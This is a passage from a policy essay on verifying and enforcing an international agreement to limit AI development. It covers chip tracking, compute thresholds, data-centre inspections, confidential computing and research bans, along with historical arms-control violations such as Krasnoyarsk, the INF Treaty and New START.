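Their prediction about AI also goes beyond their evidence. They left out technologies that merely improve other weapons, such as microprocessors and communications, partly because states have had little reason to limit them. Yet they describe AI as this kind of enabling technology. Their cases therefore provide little evidence of what happens when states have a strong reason to limit such a technology.

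They also do not discuss a cap on the training of frontier models. If a cap applied to every large training run, nobody would need to tell military from civilian AI. Coe and Vaynman similarly mention that in the 1920s the powers could in theory have banned all motor vehicles, including civilian ones, to avoid having to work out which were meant for war. That ban would have deprived them of cars and lorries, and a cap on AI training would likewise deprive both countries of the civilian benefits of stronger models.

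Coe and Vaynman do not discuss AI, but if secret AI work could bring the quick and decisive gains that critics fear, an agreement would need very close monitoring by their formula. They assume that a state reveals new weapons as soon as it has them, to bargain from strength. But a government that had secretly built a much better model might hide it and use it to build the next one. It would then keep benefiting from the agreement after breaking it, which would make cheating more attractive than the formula implies.

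Nitze's reason for tolerating a few hidden missiles is also weaker for AI. He relied on the Soviet Union having to test the missiles and train troops where American intelligence could watch. A developer can test a model inside the data centre where it was trained.

Inspections of data centres would be risky for both governments. Inspectors might learn how a developer trains its models, or even copy the weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. An American company with a technical lead would have more to lose from this than a Chinese competitor. Chinese leaders might worry more about exposing other secrets, since Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be most dangerous for governments that keep much of their country's affairs secret. Inspections would also reveal the locations and weak points of each side's data centres, which Katzke and Futerman argue a frightened rival might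 want to attack.

Coe and Vaynman suggest that a neutral body could do the checking and report only whether a state was complying. Both sides would have to trust it to report honestly and to keep out spies, and the CIA's use of the inspections in Iraq shows why they might not. Better surveillance, perhaps aided by AI, could reduce the need for inspectors. But *Emerging Technology and the Transparency-Security Tradeoff in Arms Control*, the Belfer Center's summary of a talk by Vaynman, raises the possibility that monitoring with AI and other new technologies would also expose more of what states want to hide.

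Governments could instead copy the 1963 nuclear test ban and limit only what they can detect, such as the largest training runs. Developers would then have a strong reason to work on algorithms that achieve more with less compute, much as the superpowers moved their tests underground. Scher and colleagues propose restricting research into algorithms as well to prevent this, but that research needs far less equipment than a large training run, so it is harder to detect.

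## Whether limits on AI development could be checked

Sacks's complaint that Americans "can't verify" Chinese restraint treats all limits on AI alike, but each kind would require inspectors to establish something different.

| What the agreement limits | What inspectors would have to establish |
|---|---|
| Chips | How many AI chips exist, where they are and who owns them |
| Size of training runs | How many operations went into each model |
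| Use of a data centre | Whether its chips are training a model or serving users |
| Release of models that fail tests | That the tested model is the one in use, and that the test measures the danger |
| Research on algorithms | What researchers, or the AI systems that assist them, are working on |
| Speed of AI-driven research | How much faster AI improves because AI helps to build it |

Chips are physical objects that inspectors can count. The speed of AI-driven research is something that even the company doing it can only estimate.

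### Finding the chips

New AI chips are fairly easy to track because so few companies can make them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, that only three firms make the fast memory these processors need, and that the Dutch company ASML alone builds the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors at these companies could record every AI chip and track it to its data centre. If tracking failed, governments could stop production.

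Existing chips are harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten cite the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It matched only 15 per cent of the total to particular sites, but it had not looked for small sites. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the rest, leaving roughly a million chips unaccounted for.

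That number will shrink as a share of the world's chips. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Broadcom's shipments of one family of AI chips in the third quarter of 2026 alone had the computing power of 2 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. But Scher and colleagues argue that the number of unmonitored chips matters more than their share, because a hidden cluster is just as powerful however many chips there are elsewhere.

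Satellites can help find large sites. A data centre with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that is unusual for a building of its size. In the single study that Koopmanschap and Barten rely on, a program that examined satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all the smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better, but the study did not test whether the program could find sites that a government had tried to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody could rule out a concealed site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

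In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Scher and Thiergart (2024) therefore prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres. Inspectors could visit declared sites, count the chips and install cameras to check that none are removed. This could start immediately if governments let the inspectors in. Later, servers in known places could locate chips by sending them signals and timing the replies, which shows roughly how far away each chip is. That would require chips with much better protection against tampering.

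### How large a forbidden training run is

Whether hidden chips matter depends on where an agreement sets its limit. The institute's draft treaty would monitor training runs above 10<sup>22</sup> operations and ban those above 10<sup>24</sup>. It would also ban further training of an existing model above 10<sup>23</sup> operations, and forbid anyone to keep more computing power than 16 H100s outside monitored sites. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Two of the other proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban only runs above 10<sup>27</sup> operations, a thousand times the draft treaty's limit of 10<sup>24</sup>.

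The table shows how long sites of different sizes would take to reach each limit. It assumes that each chip performs 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second, a realistic figure for training on H100s. The last column follows Koopmanschap and Barten, except for the bottom row, which applies their reasoning to a smaller site.

| H100s at the site | Time to reach 10<sup>24</sup> | Time to reach 10<sup>27</sup> | What satellites can show |
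|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 9.5 months | A data centre, unless its owner conceals it well |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 8 years | Usually a data centre, unless its owner conceals it |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 79 years | Little that sets it apart from other buildings |
| 100 | 9.5 months | About 800 years | Nothing distinctive |
| 16 | 5 years | About 5,000 years | Nothing distinctive |

A limit of 10<sup>27</sup> is much easier to check than one of 10<sup>24</sup>, because a site that could break it within a year would have to be very large. To check the lower limit, governments would have to find sites that satellites would probably miss, which is why the draft treaty puts such a low cap on unmonitored chips. But the higher limit would also allow far more capable models, including any that turned out to be dangerous.

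### What a known data centre is doing

Once inspectors have found a data centre, they still need to know what its chips are doing. Scher and Thiergart describe a method in which the operator records what each chip did and for how long. Inspectors rerun a sample of the recorded work on a computer that both sides trust and check that the results match. They then work out whether the unexplained chip time would have been enough for a forbidden training run.

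The stricter the limit, the more accurately inspectors must account for how chips are used. In 30 days, a site with 100,000 chips has 72 million chip-hours available. If inspectors cannot account for 1 per cent of that time, the missing 720,000 chip-hours are enough for about 10<sup>24</sup> operations, the draft treaty's limit for a whole training run. If the limit were 10<sup>27</sup>, the same gap would be enough for only about a thousandth of it.

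An agreement could also allow a data centre to serve users but not to train models. Machines training a model together constantly exchange large amounts of data about how to adjust it, whereas a model answering questions mostly sends and receives text. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing the chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. The data centre could still run models efficiently for users, but would be of little use for a large training run. Inspectors would need physical access to the building but would not have to see any code.

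This is one of the more practical ideas in the survey, though it depends on a distinction between training models and running them that is becoming less clear. Developers increasingly train models on text written by other models, so a data centre that only runs models may still be producing training data.

### Six layers of checking

The most detailed general design comes from Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper for RAND. They reviewed the existing research and interviewed 18 experts in subjects such as computer security, hardware and international relations. Their design covers AI work that occupies thousands of advanced chips for several months. Inspectors would have to answer four questions about it:

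- Did the developer do what it declared?
- Did the declared work follow the rules?
- Did known data centres also do large amounts of undeclared work?
- Are there large data centres, or scattered collections of chips, that nobody has declared?

A government that wants to cheat will do so where it is least likely to be caught, so the system is only about as good as the worst of its answers to the four questions. Baker and colleagues propose six layers of checks, each of which could in principle help answer all four.

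| Layer | What it observes | Main weakness | Readiness in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features inside AI chips | The code and data that each chip uses | Inspectors may not trust the companies that design and make the chips | Early versions exist, but are probably not secure against a state |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips | The best versions require new equipment around the chips | Needs development |
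| Physical sensors | Power use, temperature and similar signs of activity | Measurements are only approximate | Needs development |
| Whistleblower programmes | Violations that staff choose to report | Few people may know, and they may be loyal | Usable soon |
| Interviews with staff | Inconsistencies in what people tell inspectors | Some people lie well | Usable soon |
| National intelligence | Communications, computer systems and human sources | Other countries may be unable to check the findings | Already exists |

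The layers partly make up for one another's weaknesses. A power meter can show that a chip was busy, but not which model it was training. Rerunning samples of the declared work helps fill that gap. Records inside a chip can show exactly what it did, but only if inspectors know the chip exists. An employee might tell them about a secret site. Staff can also protect the technical layers, because tampering with thousands of devices requires people who might talk. OpenAI credited 287 people with contributing to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind credited 1,254 for Gemini, but a secret project may need fewer people as AI takes over more of the work.

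Several imperfect checks can be effective together. If three checks each have a 50 per cent chance of catching a violation and fail independently, the chance that at least one catches it is 87.5 per cent. In practice, checks that rely on people may fail together. A government can make whistleblowing, truthful interviews and foreign recruitment all less likely by choosing a few loyal researchers and watching them closely.

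Baker and colleagues conclude that states could "eventually" verify compliance, and they found a plausible way to deal with every technical problem they identified. They expect that checks relying on people would provide some assurance with little preparation, but they think a determined state could probably get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from the University of Oxford, judges that if governments made a serious effort, they could check the development and use of AI in data centres within a few years, partly by installing specialised equipment. Scher and Thiergart thought that engineers could design and test one type of tamper-resistant device in less than two years and then add it to existing chips, but said that the vast majority of the methods they surveyed needed years of research.

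Adding devices to existing chips would avoid the cost of replacing them, which Baker and colleagues calculate at $120 billion for 4 million H100s at $30,000 each.

Scher and Thiergart's survey and the draft treaty both make up for missing monitoring technology by giving inspectors more access. Under the treaty, inspectors would have ongoing physical access to the chips from the start. If engineers later developed secure monitoring devices, the parties could reduce the number of inspections and allow more uses of AI. Starting with inspections makes an early agreement technically possible, but governments would have to accept the most intrusive checks when they trust each other least.

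### Showing compliance without showing the model

Better technology could make checks less intrusive. Governments and companies mainly want to protect their models' weights, as well as their training methods and data. *Confidential computing*, a security feature of some chips, is meant to let inspectors test a model without seeing any of these:

1. The developer and the inspectors agree on a testing program and examine its code.
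2. The developer supplies the model and the inspectors supply the test questions, both in encrypted form.
3. The chip allows only the agreed program to decrypt them.
4. The program runs the test and releases only the agreed result, with a digital signature to show where it came from.

The test result may be a single word, "pass" or "fail". This protects the developer because a model's weights can take up terabytes, and nobody can copy them from one word. But if the result is "fail", inspectors will want to know why, and even a few kilobytes of explanation could reveal part of a valuable algorithm.

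Inspectors also need to know that nobody has altered the equipment. *Tamper-evident* hardware shows traces if someone has opened or changed it, so inspectors can check a random sample of devices. Baker and colleagues also propose computing centres that neither side controls alone. The inspectors would supply and run the computers, while the inspected country would guard the building and control what information left it.

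The UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the privacy-technology nonprofit OpenMined have already used confidential computing for a safety test in which the parties could keep their information private. An article in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, argues that others could use the same approach at scale today. But the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative doubts that tools from industry will be secure enough for arms control.

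Both judgements may be right, because the trial involved partners who wanted it to succeed. Two rival governments would each have to assume that the other's intelligence agencies were trying to defeat the equipment. Past failures of such hardware give them reason to worry. Baker and colleagues cite several cases in which individual researchers with small budgets broke the security features of leading companies' chips. Intel reported that in 2024 researchers found 55 weaknesses in its own and AMD's confidential computing and related security technology.

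Researchers are looking for monitoring designs that require less trust in any single chip. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), a paper from a leading machine-learning conference, proposes monitoring the connection between a group of AI computers and the outside world. This would give inspectors a raw record of what the computers had done, but they would need other methods to decide whether that activity was allowed. *If you can't trust then verify*, a post on the LessWrong forum, explains a draft scheme with a similar aim by a researcher named Cankaya. Rival governments would still have to try such designs on each other.

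Scher and Thiergart note that the science of testing AI models is still at an early stage. Even with perfectly secure equipment, inspectors might therefore prove that a model had passed its tests without knowing whether it was safe. They would also have to make sure that the developer released the same model it had tested.

### Research on algorithms

The draft treaty's ban on some research into algorithms would be much harder to check than its cap on training runs. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), Aaron Scher, the treaty's lead author, considers how governments might enforce such a ban.

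Scher cites a finding that about half of the new techniques behind the AI models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 came from experiments that needed fewer than eight H100 chips. Scher knows of no method that inspectors could use to reliably find every group of chips that small.

But a technique that works in a small experiment often fails in a large model. Testing whether it improves the most advanced systems usually takes many more chips, which makes the research easier to detect. Also, probably only tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

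Scher lists 28 ways to check or support a research ban. Many of them have precedents:

- **Rewards for informants.** An American programme for reporting financial crime pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.
- **Inspections at short notice.** Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand an inspection of any site in another member state, which has no right to refuse. No member has yet used this power.
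- **Automated code review.** An AI system could read a company's code and report only signs of forbidden research, so that human inspectors would not see the rest.
- **Tests for unexplained progress.** If a company's models improve by more than permitted methods can explain, someone may have broken the ban.

Scher guesses that making such research illegal would reduce it to 1 to 10 per cent of its earlier level, because most companies and researchers obey the law. He calls this figure speculative. A ban would also be less of a deterrent if a government were running the secret project, since its researchers would not fear their own police.

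If AI systems come to do most of the research, a secret project could copy them instead of recruiting people. AI systems would be harder to find than human researchers, especially if they ran on ordinary computers. But in known laboratories, inspectors could monitor them far more closely than they could monitor people, with fewer legal and ethical objections.

### Evaluators inside companies

The embedded evaluators in Amodei's plan would check a company from the inside. The American nuclear power regulator has done something similar since 1978, keeping full-time inspectors at every plant. Evaluators with lasting access can compare what managers tell them with what staff do, and notice changes between formal reviews.

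The article in AI Frontiers that proposed inspections of the largest computing jobs would extend this idea to rival states by placing American and Chinese inspectors in each other's leading AI companies. The inspectors could question employees, examine equipment and read internal messages, code and records of computer use, but could not change anything. The inspections would need no new technology, because companies already collect much of this information for their own purposes.

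Inspectors inside AI companies would learn the companies' secrets. An article in AI Frontiers replies that companies already keep their secrets badly, since employees change jobs and foreign spies can bribe employees or break into company systems. That may be true, but a government trying to stop such leaks has little reason to authorize them. The article also compares the idea to the inspections in which Americans and Russians counted each other's nuclear warheads. Inspectors can count warheads without learning how to build one, but inspectors who read an AI company's research records may learn exactly how to copy its work. Even with inspectors in known companies, governments would still need chip tracking to rule out a secret laboratory elsewhere.

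#### METR's assessment of Anthropic

An assessment in autumn 2026 showed how much outsiders can learn when a company cooperates. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, spent 11 weeks studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic gave METR internal data, including test scores for unreleased models, and let it interview staff. The assessment was separate from Amodei's plan for embedded evaluators, but Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said it illustrated well why such evaluators were needed, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

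METR found that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR was confident that faster growth in the company's training compute had not caused the acceleration. METR attributed most of it to AI, which was mainly assisting human researchers.

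Outsiders could not easily have seen that Anthropic's progress was accelerating. The blogger thezvi observes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that anyone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue that, apart from one jump, the rate of progress had not changed. The acceleration became clear only when METR included Anthropic's unreleased models.

Even inside the company, the speed-up was hard to measure. Staff who used the best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, a far larger figure than the change in benchmark scores. In a May 2026 review of an earlier Anthropic report, METR (2026) had already warned that a staff survey offered little evidence about risk, partly because of its small sample and the way it framed its questions. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, argues that a jump in the amount of code a company writes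 does not show an equal jump in the speed of its research. If programming takes up half of a project's time, for example, even instant programming would only double the project's speed.

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information before METR published its findings, according to a METR text reproduced in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* ("AI development is advancing ever faster"). METR could freely publish its general conclusions about risk and say whether they depended on redacted material. But Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR considered most informative. METR said the public therefore had to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal, especially since much of the redacted evidence was open to several interpretations.

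McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He said the details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR.

This is a mild version of the transparency–security trade-off, between a company and a reviewer it had invited. It would be more severe under a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, because the best evidence that a laboratory was keeping to the limit would also show a rival how to speed up. The neutral body that Coe and Vaynman suggest would publish only its verdict, much as METR did. METR depends on donations and accepts no payment for its assessments, though NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* notes that AI companies give it free access to their models.

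The verdict might also be too imprecise to enforce. Overall, METR estimated that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. If a treaty had capped AI progress at 1.5 times its earlier rate, that range would have been consistent with both compliance and a serious violation. Governments could instead limit things that inspectors can measure, such as how much computing power a company devotes to AI research agents or how long those agents may work without human approval. These limits would be easier to enforce, but a company might still speed up its research while obeying them.

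### Why sceptics expect checking to fail

Sceptics can accept that inspectors would learn a great deal at declared sites and still doubt that this would be enough, because a government that wanted to cheat would do so with chips hidden elsewhere. If its rival could not find those chips, inspections would cover only the computing power that the government had chosen to declare.

Better algorithms would make this problem worse every year. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given level of capability fall by two-thirds each year. After just over four years at that rate, a model that takes 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train today would take only 10<sup>22</sup>, which is below the draft treaty's threshold for monitoring. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the necessary operations by a factor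 of about seven, or roughly two years' progress. To keep up, governments would have to lower their limits repeatedly and monitor ever smaller groups of chips, perhaps eventually including personal computers.

Running a model is getting cheaper even faster. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score had been falling about 13-fold a year. Estimates vary widely with the test and the level of performance. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one study that found annual declines of about 3-fold and 25-fold on two mathematics tests, and another that found declines of 10-fold to 1,000-fold in the price of using models. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics chip were a year or less behind the frontier.

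These figures are for using models, whereas the threefold decline is for training them. A model that runs cheaply at home may still have needed a large data centre to train, where inspectors could have stopped the training. Falling prices therefore threaten limits on how people use AI more than they threaten a cap on training. They weaken the cap indirectly, because a secret laboratory could run more AI systems as researchers on the same number of chips.

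Inspectors would also struggle to keep up with AI progress. If AI improves at twice its former rate, a monitoring device that takes two years to develop will have to monitor systems that have advanced by what used to be four years' progress. Inspectors also could not tell from outside measures whether a secret laboratory had begun to improve its own AI rapidly, since METR needed internal data to detect the acceleration even at a company that was cooperating.

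The sceptics' case is weaker if an agreement slows the trends they rely on. Suppose a research ban cut progress in algorithms to a tenth of its current rate, in line with the upper end of Scher's guess about research effort. The fall from 10<sup>24</sup> to 10<sup>22</sup> operations would then take about 42 years instead of four. If governments also tracked every new chip, a secret project would have to rely on chips already hidden when the agreement began. But this assumes that the ban and the tracking both work, and the research ban is among the hardest limits to check.

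Baker and colleagues concede that no agreement could permanently keep a particular level of AI capability out of reach, because chips and algorithms will keep improving. They see verification as a way to watch the most advanced systems so that governments can understand new capabilities and prepare defences before those capabilities spread. If governments needed longer than expected, they could gain time by limiting the production of AI chips, though Baker and colleagues warn that this would be costly.

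## What happens after a violation is found

Once inspectors report a violation, only governments can respond to it. Fred Iklé, a RAND strategist who later directed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, made this point in "After Detection—What?", a *Foreign Affairs* article from January 1961. American officials were then arguing about how to detect secret nuclear tests. Iklé's central claim was that even a high chance of detection will not deter a government that thinks it can "discourage, circumvent, or absorb" the reaction to its cheating (quoted in Roberts 2001, *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*).

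Suppose inspectors catch 90 per cent of violations, but the injured government acts on only one in five of those. A cheat then has an 18 per cent chance of facing a penalty. Inspectors who caught only 30 per cent would deter more cheating if their government always acted.

### Why governments may not respond

Iklé expected little from world opinion after a violation, because people soon forget. He thought economic and political sanctions might deter a cautious government, but the injured country might drop them to protect policies that mattered more to it.

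Iklé divided military responses into two kinds. *Restorative* measures recreate the situation that would have existed without the agreement, for example by rebuilding the weapons that the injured country gave up. They are a weak deterrent, because a cheat who gets caught ends up no worse off than if nobody had signed. Iklé summed up the cheat's view as "heads you lose, tails we're even". *Punitive* measures leave the cheat worse off, but they also require what he called a double sacrifice from the injured country, which must spend more on defence and risk a more intense arms race.

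Iklé also thought that democratic governments might find it politically difficult to respond. Ranger (1987) went further in *A Positive Compliance Regime for the INF Treaty* and argued that they try to reject even persuasive evidence. In 1936 an accidental explosion forced the Italian cruiser *Gorizia* into a British dockyard at Gibraltar. The British measured the ship and found it at least 10 per cent heavier than the Washington Naval Treaty allowed. They considered protesting but did nothing, because they wanted better relations with Italy and its signature on a new naval treaty.

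Evidence that convinces one government may not convince others. Roberts recalls that the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union and its allies of using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia. The administration failed to win support for the charge, and many friendly governments concluded that American evidence was unreliable. Governments could similarly doubt an accusation that China had secretly trained an AI model if the evidence depended on intelligence that Washington would not publish.

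Critics usually say that it is naive to trust the rival. Iklé's argument implies that, even with perfect inspections, it may also be naive for Americans to expect their own leaders to act on the results, especially leaders who have staked their reputations on the agreement.

### Whether states mostly keep their agreements

The legal scholars Abram and Antonia Chayes thought this approach put too much weight on punishment. In the early 1990s, they argued that most states comply with most of their agreements, although other states rarely punish violations. They attributed most lapses to ambiguous terms, governments that lack the capacity to comply, and social or economic changes beyond a government's control. They recommended better procedures for settling disputes, technical and financial help, and more openness.

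They also considered deliberate cheating, and thought a high chance of discovery would deter it whether or not sanctions followed, because a violation brings less benefit once others know about it. Iklé had denied this. Antonia Chayes (2006) still counted deterrence, along with reassurance, among the critical functions of verification.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept that compliance is high but doubt that this shows enforcement is unnecessary. States may comply because they sign agreements that require little of them. The paper compares this to a school orchestra that makes few mistakes after its rehearsals have been cut. A school official concludes that rehearsals are useless, but the orchestra may have switched to easier music.

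Downs and colleagues call an agreement *deep* if it makes states act very differently from how they would have acted without it. In their model of a trade treaty, two countries start with tariffs of 100 per cent. As the agreed cut grows, the temptation to cheat rises faster than the benefit of the treaty. The threat of a trade war lasting two periods is enough to deter cheating on a cut of 5 per cent, but even the threat of a permanent trade war cannot deter cheating on a cut of more than about 37 per cent.

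They point to arms control, where many well-kept agreements were shallow. SALT II would have let the superpowers increase their nuclear weapons by 50 to 70 per cent, much as they already planned. The Washington Naval Treaty required more, and its members violated it repeatedly. Ambiguous wording explains some of those violations, but it does not explain why Japan built a cruiser 20 per cent heavier than it announced.

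The best test of enforcement's effect would compare equally deep agreements with strong and weak enforcement. Few deep agreements have weak enforcement, perhaps because states avoid signing them. In one set of environmental agreements, depth and enforcement had a correlation of 0.74. This suggests that governments think deep agreements need enforcement, but it does not show that enforcement makes them work.

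Some arms treaties from the end of the Cold War required deep cuts but were lightly enforced. Downs and colleagues acknowledge that these could support the Chayeses' argument, but point out that the Soviet political system was collapsing. Moscow might have made many of the cuts anyway. If so, compliance should have weakened once Russia wanted the weapons again.

### Three violations

In *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements*, Koch, Scheber and Guthe (2018) studied four serious violations and found that only one was corrected peacefully. That violation was the Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. They acknowledge that choosing only violations may have skewed their sample.

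#### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

The ABM Treaty permitted new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outwards. A large radar in the interior could help guide a nationwide missile defence. In July 1983 American intelligence found such a radar under construction more than 700 kilometres from the nearest Soviet border. Soviet officials said it would track objects in space, which the treaty allowed, but its design and location were poorly suited to that.

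Ambiguity and incapacity do not explain this violation. According to Koch and colleagues, most former Soviet officials say the radar was for early warning. Permafrost would have made a legal site at Norilsk much harder to build on. Some accounts say the Soviet government knew that building at Krasnoyarsk would break the treaty but expected Washington to treat the breach as a technicality, which is the calculation Iklé had described.

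The United States insisted that the Soviet Union dismantle the radar but did little to punish it. In March 1987 President Reagan called compliance with past agreements an "essential prerequisite" for new ones, and that December he signed the INF Treaty. A month before the signing, Ranger complained that the United States had done nothing, and he wanted it to threaten to end the ABM Treaty unless the radar was gone within a year.

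Mikhail Gorbachev first tried to trade the radar for concessions, such as a halt to work on American radars in Greenland and Britain. In September 1989, six years after its discovery, he agreed to dismantle it without conditions. His foreign minister publicly admitted the violation the following month.

The Soviet Union gained little from the violation, since the radar never went into service. Without the treaty, it could have finished the radar without breaking any promise, so the United States was probably better off having the treaty. The Chayeses can say that persistent complaints succeeded without punishment. But from 1988 the United States also refused to conclude a treaty on strategic weapons while the violation continued, and Gorbachev wanted better relations. Koch and colleagues think the Soviet Union might have resisted longer under another leader.

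#### Russia's breach of the INF Treaty

The INF Treaty's inspections ended in 2001. According to American officials, Russia began flight tests of a forbidden ground-launched cruise missile, the 9M729, in the late 2000s. It tested the missile at long range from a fixed launcher and at ranges under 500 kilometres from a mobile one. The treaty allowed some tests from fixed launchers, so each series could look legal by itself.

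The United States raised the matter with Russia in 2013 and publicly accused it in July 2014. Russia denied the charge and said that American missile defence launchers in Europe broke the treaty. By 2017 Russia was deploying the missile. President Trump announced in October 2018 that the United States would leave the treaty, and the withdrawal took effect on 2 August 2019, five years after the public accusation.

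Russia gained a weapon that the United States had agreed not to build. For those five years, the treaty left the United States worse off in this one category, although it could still launch similar missiles from ships and aircraft. Over the treaty's whole life, the balance looks better for the United States, because the Soviet Union had destroyed more than twice as many missiles as it did.

Trachtenberg treats Russia's breach of the INF Treaty as proof that Moscow exploits American compliance. Perkovich, in *No Losers*, calls secret cheating illegitimate but suggests it can also be a sign that an agreement has become unbalanced. In 2007 Vladimir Putin complained that several of Russia's neighbours were free to build missiles that Russia had given up. The treaty's other parties could have tried harder to renegotiate, though China had no wish to join.

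This case supports Downs and colleagues, who wrote while Russia was still complying. Once Russia wanted the missiles again, complying with the treaty required a real sacrifice, and the prospect of a weak response did not deter Russia from violating it. The American withdrawal was also restorative in Iklé's sense. It allowed the United States to build the same weapons, but it also let Russia deploy more of them openly.

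#### The end of New START

New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. The two governments stopped inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic, the kind of practical difficulty the Chayeses emphasize. In August 2022 Russia refused to let them resume. Washington declared Russia in violation in January 2023, and the next month Putin suspended Russian participation, citing American support for Ukraine. He promised to respect the treaty's numerical limits.

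The United States responded faster than in the earlier cases. In March 2023 it stopped giving Russia detailed data on its forces, and in June it stopped sending most notifications about missile movements. Russia gained little from hiding information about its own forces, because it lost access to information about American ones. American officials later judged that Russia might have slightly exceeded the warhead limit for parts of 2024, but without any large-scale build-up.

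Russia's violation left the United States worse off than full compliance would have, but probably no worse off than it would have been with no agreement, since New START's limits seem to have largely held. Downs and colleagues would say that Russia respected the limits because it did not want many more weapons. The violation did not end the treaty, which expired without a replacement on 5 February 2026 because its terms allowed only one extension and the two governments had used it in 2021.

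### Resuming development

A limit on the pace of AI would be a deep agreement, because both countries are investing heavily to go faster. Response times of five or six years would be far too slow. The other side's simplest response to a violation would be to resume development, but it would have to do so before the violator's lead became decisive.

The nuclear powers faced a similar problem in 1961, after they had stopped testing in late 1958 without a treaty. The Soviet Union resumed on 1 September 1961 and carried out dozens of tests that autumn. This was not strictly a violation, because President Eisenhower had already declared the United States free to resume. The United States resumed underground tests within two weeks but needed until April 1962 to begin a new series in the atmosphere. The delay showed that a country that stops may need months to restart.

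American senators remembered this when they considered the Partial Test Ban Treaty in 1963. According to Ranger, Senator Henry Jackson made support for it conditional on safeguards, which included keeping weapons laboratories strong and being ready to test in the atmosphere again. An AI developer could similarly keep its chips, research staff and plans for the next training run ready during a pause. But a country that intended to cheat could use the same preparations for breakout.

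ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* gives some idea of how far behind a paused American developer might fall. It estimates that Chinese models trail American ones by six or seven months, and would trail by 13 or 14 if Chinese companies could not follow American work. They follow it by training on the outputs of American models, copying proven methods and buying data after its price has fallen. They would have less to copy if American companies released fewer advances.

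The leading American companies also have about 16 times as much compute as their Chinese competitors. ChinaTalk cites an estimate that this advantage alone gives them a lead of about 13 months. If each halving of compute shortens the lead by the same amount, that amount is a little over three months, so American companies could give up half of their compute and keep much of their lead. ChinaTalk concludes that restrictions would shrink the lead but probably not eliminate it.

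These estimates suggest that the United States could recover from a short violation that it discovered quickly. They are less informative about a secret project that had begun to use AI to improve itself, since past trends might no longer apply. A hidden Chinese model would also be harder for American companies to copy than public American models are for Chinese companies. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) considers it a blunder to halt AI and later resume from a worse position. He sees pacing as different because governments can adjust the speed. Under a pacing agreement, the injured side could speed up in stages as evidence of cheating accumulated.

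The threat to resume may be hardest to believe when it comes from a government that takes the dangers of AI seriously. In the trust dilemma described earlier, a state whose rival races gets 1 by racing too and 0 by holding back, so it would resume. But if its leaders fear that a joint race will end in disaster and value it at −1, they would rather let the rival get ahead. A rival that knew this could cheat without expecting them to resume. Such a government needs a way to punish cheating that doesn't restart the race.

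### Penalties agreed in advance

Governments can respond to a violation faster if they have already decided what to do. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* describes an AI agreement in which the parties would define in advance what counts as a significant breach and what its consequences are. For instance, refusing inspectors entry for more than a few days could count as a breach even if nobody could prove what was happening inside the building.

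Ranger gives a 1930s example of a response that needed no new debate. Congress authorized President Franklin Roosevelt to replace battleships if another naval power started building replacements. Roosevelt decided the condition had been met, and the United States built two battleships. The threat was believable because Congress had approved the response before anyone had to accuse a particular country.

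A government might not impose a penalty even if it was named in advance. Its leaders must first decide that a violation has occurred, and they may interpret the evidence generously to avoid a crisis. A neutral body could decide instead, but then each government would have to accept that outsiders might trigger a serious confrontation.

### Salib and Goldstein's throttling proposal

In October 2026 Salib and Goldstein proposed a way to put pressure on China before any agreement exists. They expect China to reject permanent second place, so they want the United States to be ready to threaten restrictions to encourage a mutual deal. The restrictions could cover the chips and rented computing power that Chinese AI companies use, or trade more broadly.

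This kind of threat works by making having no deal less attractive. The numbers below are invented, and higher numbers are better for China.

| China's options | Without throttling | With throttling |
|---|---|---|
| Keep racing, with some chance of catching up | 5 | 3 |
| Accept a deal that lets it stay close or draw level | 4 | 4 |
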